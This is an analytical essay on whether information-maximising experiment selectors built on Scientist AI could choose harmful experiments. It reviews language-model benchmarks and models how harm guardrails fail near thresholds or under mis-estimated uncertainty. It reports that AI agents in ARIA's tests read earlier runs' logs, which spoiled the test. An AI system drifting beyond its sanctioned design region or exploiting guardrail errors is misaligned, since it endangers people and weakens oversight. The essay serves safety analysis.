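A user could still build an experiment selector from the estimator's answers. Suppose two theories are equally likely, and a solution turns blue with probability 90 per cent under the first and 10 per cent under the second. From these figures, the user can calculate that the experiment would give an expected 0.37 nats of information about which theory is true. A program could repeat this for a thousand experiments and rank them, even though the estimator has no goals. Fornasiere and colleagues propose using another copy of the system to filter out questions whose answers are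 likely to cause significant harm. That filter would need to account for the possibility that a question about an experiment's outcome may lead someone to run it.

### How well current systems choose experiments

A selector is more likely to find the extreme experiments in a large design region if it is good at judging which experiments are informative. Researchers have tested this ability in *large language models*, the AI systems behind chatbots.

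*BoxingGym* (Gandhi, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents ten simulated environments, including the spread of a disease and how people choose between immediate and delayed rewards. Each environment is a known probabilistic model, so the researchers can calculate the expected information gain of any experiment. They compare the gain from each experiment a language model chooses with that of the best of 100 random experiments, and call the shortfall *regret*. Of the six models they tested, GPT-4o had the lowest regret.

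Choosing experiments didn't always help GPT-4o make better predictions. An error of zero here matches always predicting the average outcome, and a negative error is better. When the researchers told the model what each environment represented, ten experiments reduced its error for a falcon population from 1.95 to −0.57 but increased its error for choices between immediate and delayed rewards from 0.32 to 0.87. Across 13 tasks, the average error fell in seven and rose in five, although some changes were small compared with the variation between runs.

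In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller (2026) tested ten language models, most of them newer than GPT-4o, on a chemistry problem. Each model had five experiments to identify which of 20 mechanisms governed a simulated reaction, and it chose the starting concentrations of the chemicals. Over 200 reactions, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, identified the mechanism more often than a method that spread its experiments evenly or one that used standard Bayesian optimisation. A program that approximated the information gain by simulating every mechanism did better still.

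Kuroki and colleagues also measured how often the experiments were near a corner of the design region, meaning within 15 per cent of a limit for both the starting chemical and the catalyst. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose such experiments 26 per cent of the time, and the program that calculated information gain chose them 25 per cent of the time. Random settings, spread evenly on the study's logarithmic scale, would be near a corner 9 per cent of the time. Choosing experiments for information therefore made corners almost three times as common, but about three-quarters of the experiments were elsewhere.

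Other tests show that language models often choose experiments badly. In *Causal Discovery Bench* (2026), poor experimental design caused 94.5 per cent of the models' mistakes, and faulty inference from the results caused the rest. Deb, Shah and Krishnan (2026), in *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark*, asked models to find the arrows of a causal graph with a limited number of interventions. The score combined how many of the true arrows a system found with how many of its proposed arrows were right. A classical statistical method scored 42.7 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 31.7 and GPT-5.4 scored 22.9, slightly below the 23.6 for random graphs. Deb and colleagues regard these results mainly as a check on their benchmark.

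ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes tests in five virtual worlds with invented laws of nature. (ARIA is the UK agency that also funds research on solar geoengineering.) GPT-5.5 discovered all five rules in the chemistry world. In the ecology, physics and genetics worlds, neither GPT-5.5 nor Gemini 3.5 Flash found more than three of the five rules in any of three attempts.

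Selectors can be much better when they calculate information gain explicitly. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, trained a model to judge biological evidence and used its probabilities to calculate which experiment to run next. This gave about 2.5 times as much information per experiment as asking the best commercial model to choose. Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, trained language models by rewarding them for information gain. The models became better at Twenty Questions, and the skill carried over to a test based on medical conversations. The experiments in that work are just questions, so it makes little difference that there is no penalty for harm.

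### From information to harm

It doesn't follow that a selector will choose harmful experiments just because it considers only information. Neither paper on Scientist AI examines this step, which requires three further conditions:

- **More disturbance has to bring more information.** This is true of a straight line, but a drug's effect may level off, and a thermometer on a wall disturbs nothing.
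- **The design region has to include harmful experiments.** If every permitted setting is safe, so is the most informative one.
- **There must be no other effective check before the experiment runs.** In the 2025 proposal, both the guardrail and the people in the laboratory could stop it.

The last condition is becoming easier to meet. ARIA describes AI systems that generate hypotheses, run experiments in automated laboratories and use the results to plan the next ones. Bengio and colleagues warn that someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly feeding its outputs and new observations back into it. Their research cycle already returns new results to the system. If a laboratory also automated the human step, the whole arrangement would be much closer to an agent, even if the predictor still had no goals.

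Even when all three conditions hold, the selector gives harm no weight, for or against. Unlike a selector designed to cause harm, it would not choose a less informative experiment because it was more harmful. If someone removes the harmful experiments from its list, it picks the most informative of the rest.

A selector that is indifferent to harm can still cause a lot of it if harm and information are correlated. Suppose both follow a bell curve across the possible experiments, with a correlation of ρ. The most informative of 100 experiments is then, on average, 2.5ρ standard deviations more harmful than a typical one. If ρ is 0.5, that is 1.25 standard deviations, and it rises to 2.4 when the selector can choose from a million experiments. The selector does no more harm than a random choice if ρ is zero, and less if ρ is negative.

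The design region can also be larger than its designers realise. In ARIA's early tests, the AI agents sometimes read the logs of previous attempts instead of discovering the rules through new experiments. ARIA points out that old logs are useful evidence, so reading them was sensible, but it spoiled the test. The researchers then isolated the runs from one another. Bengio and colleagues anticipate a more serious version of this problem, in which a system that designs experiments interferes with the sources of its information. They propose to exclude such interference from the permitted experiments, which requires someone to recognise it in advance.

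### What a harm threshold does to the choice

A guardrail that blocks experiments above a harm threshold restricts which experiments can be chosen but doesn't change the criterion for choosing among them. If harm and information both increase with the amplitude of the intervention, the most informative permitted experiment is just below the threshold, so a selector that maximises information will keep choosing experiments there. Similarly, the best dose-finding designs put many patients at the highest permitted dose.

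Small errors in the guardrail therefore matter. Bengio and colleagues don't calculate how often a guardrail would fail, but a simple model gives a rough idea. Suppose any dial setting above 8 does damage, and the guardrail has to estimate this limit separately for each experiment. The errors in its estimates are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

If the selector always runs at the estimated limit, it exceeds the true limit half the time, because the estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. A safety margin reduces this risk. The table shows the effects of different margins, with the information calculated at the average setting for s = 1.

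| Margin, in standard deviations | Average setting | Chance of damage, one experiment | Chance of any damage, 100 experiments | Information per experiment, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 50% | almost 100% | 2.09 |
| 1.645 | 6.4 | 5% | 99.4% | 1.86 |
| 3.3 | 4.7 | 0.05% | 5% | 1.57 |

A 5 per cent risk of damage may be acceptable for one experiment, but at that risk the chance of completing 100 independent experiments without damage is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6 per cent. To keep the total risk at 5 per cent, the guardrail needs a margin of about 3.3 standard deviations. On this dial, the wider margin reduces the information from each experiment by only a quarter, but the experimenter needs almost three times as many readings for the same precision.

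The figure of 3.3 depends on errors following a bell curve. If large errors are more common than that, the margin gives much less protection. Under a standard alternative, the t-distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation, the chance of at least one breach in 100 experiments is 41 per cent.

The guardrail may also make the same error in every experiment. With a margin of 1.645 standard deviations, there would then be a 5 per cent chance that all 100 experiments would do damage; otherwise none would. People could stop after the first accident, provided they notice it and can recover from it.

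A selector may not need to run many experiments to find the guardrail's mistakes. Suppose it chooses the most informative experiment that the guardrail passes from a list of 1,000, of which 100 are dangerous. The guardrail passes every safe experiment and passes each dangerous one with probability 5 per cent. If the dangerous experiments are also the 100 most informative, the selector picks a dangerous one whenever the guardrail passes at least one, which again happens 99.4 per cent of the time if the errors are independent. If danger and information are unrelated, the chance of picking a dangerous experiment is only about 0.6 per cent.

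Random sampling, as in the 2025 proposal, would help here. Suppose each dangerous experiment is twice as informative as a safe one, and the generator samples in proportion to information. With five dangerous experiments left on the list, each draw has a 1.1 per cent chance of picking one, but the chance of picking at least one over 100 draws is 67 per cent.

### When harm is hardest to predict

An experiment gives a lot of information when the theories predict different outcomes. If the harm depends on the same unknowns, the theories also make different predictions about the harm.

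Bengio and colleagues consider two equally good theories, only one of which predicts that an action is harmful. An ordinary training method might settle on either theory and be confident in it, whereas their method would average the two. Suppose the first theory predicts that an experiment will burst a vessel and the second predicts that the vessel will hold. Running the experiment would show which theory is right and yield 0.69 nats, the most that anyone can learn about two equally likely theories. But averaging the theories gives an estimated 50 per cent probability of harm, so the guardrail would block the experiment.

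If the first theory has a probability of 1 per cent, the experiment gives only 0.056 nats. When the only thing to learn is whether harm occurs, a guardrail that blocks every experiment with a probability of harm above 1 per cent therefore blocks the most informative ones. In this case, the disagreement between the theories makes the system more cautious, as its designers intend.

This protection depends on the system giving each theory the right weight and leaving none out. Bengio and colleagues compare the search for theories to looking for mountains with only an altimeter, and concede that the search may miss some theories. They suggest giving the system every theory that people have already proposed. A harmful mechanism that nobody has thought of would still add nothing to the estimated risk. Such a mechanism is more likely to matter far from the existing data, because its effects close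 to the data would probably already be visible. For many models, the most informative settings are also far from the data.

A guardrail can also use the right theory but understate the uncertainty. Suppose the pressure in the vessel rises by an estimated 1 bar per unit on the dial, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the vessel bursts at 10 bar. The standard deviation of the pressure at setting x is then 0.2x bar. Both this uncertainty and the information that a reading gives about the rate grow with the setting. A guardrail that allows a 1 per cent risk should permit settings up to 6.8. If it mistakenly halves the standard deviation, it permits settings up to 8.1, where the real risk is 12 per cent.

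A highly informative experiment doesn't always have an unreliable harm estimate. Two theories may differ completely on which gene makes a plant's flowers red, while both imply that crossing two plants is safe. The harm estimate can then be accurate even for the most informative experiment.

The tests by Igoe and colleagues suggest that today's models are far from giving reliable probability estimates. The researchers asked Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol how likely various biological hypotheses were to be true, given the results of related experiments. Half the hypotheses were true. When one true and one false hypothesis are picked at random, the models give the true one the higher probability about three-quarters of the time. Yet by a standard measure of accuracy, neither model's probabilities were significantly better than answering 50 per cent every time. None of the questions was about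 harm, but a guardrail with a threshold needs accurate probabilities as well as a good ranking. This matters in the short term because Bengio and colleagues plan to start by adapting existing language models into guardrails.

Training helped considerably, but less in unfamiliar fields. When Igoe and colleagues trained a model on two areas of biology and tested it on a third, its probabilities were still on the right scale, but it was much worse at telling true hypotheses from false ones. A guardrail with the same weakness might assign the average risk to nearly every experiment in a new field, so a threshold would block almost all of them or almost none.

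Bengio and colleagues propose a stricter threshold when the estimated probability of harm is uncertain. They expect more computing power to reduce errors from imperfect training. But computing power can't replace missing data, and near a dangerous limit, the only way to get that data may be to run the experiments the guardrail is supposed to judge. SafeOpt approaches such limits in small steps, but it needs a safe starting point and a harm it can measure immediately.

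### Four ways to reduce the risk

People can set the design region and refuse individual experiments, as they do in the 2025 proposal. This is the most direct protection, because the selector can only choose experiments they allow. But they have to know which settings are safe, as they do when setting the ranges for causal discovery. If they rely on the system's own explanation of an experiment, they may make the same errors as the guardrail. They also have less time for each proposal as the number of proposals grows.

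An extreme setting may be harmless if the experiment is well contained. The corners in the chemistry test by Kuroki and colleagues are high or low concentrations in a simulated reaction, and a real version in a small sealed vessel might endanger nobody. Most laboratory experiments are extreme only in this limited sense. But containment can fail, and some questions are about what happens outside the vessel. Researchers can use a chamber to study how aerosol droplets grow, but not how the monsoon responds to them.

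Simulations can replace some trials, and Bengio and colleagues explicitly allow people to simulate the proposed experiments. A simulation shows what a theory implies, which is useful if nobody has yet compared those implications with existing data. But when two theories already fit everything known, the experimenter needs new data to tell which is true, because simulating each theory only produces that theory's own predictions.

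Finally, the experimenter can subtract a penalty for harm from the information gain, as in penalised dose-finding designs. A large enough penalty can rule out dangerous experiments, because the information available is limited. With 20 equally likely theories, no series of experiments can be expected to give more than ln 20, or about 3 nats. If the penalty for a catastrophe is 300 nats, any experiment with more than a 1 per cent chance of causing one scores worse than doing nothing. Someone still has to choose the penalty, and the program has to multiply it by an estimated probability of catastrophe. If the true probability is 5 per cent but the estimate is 0.1 per cent, the program subtracts 0.3 nats instead of 15.
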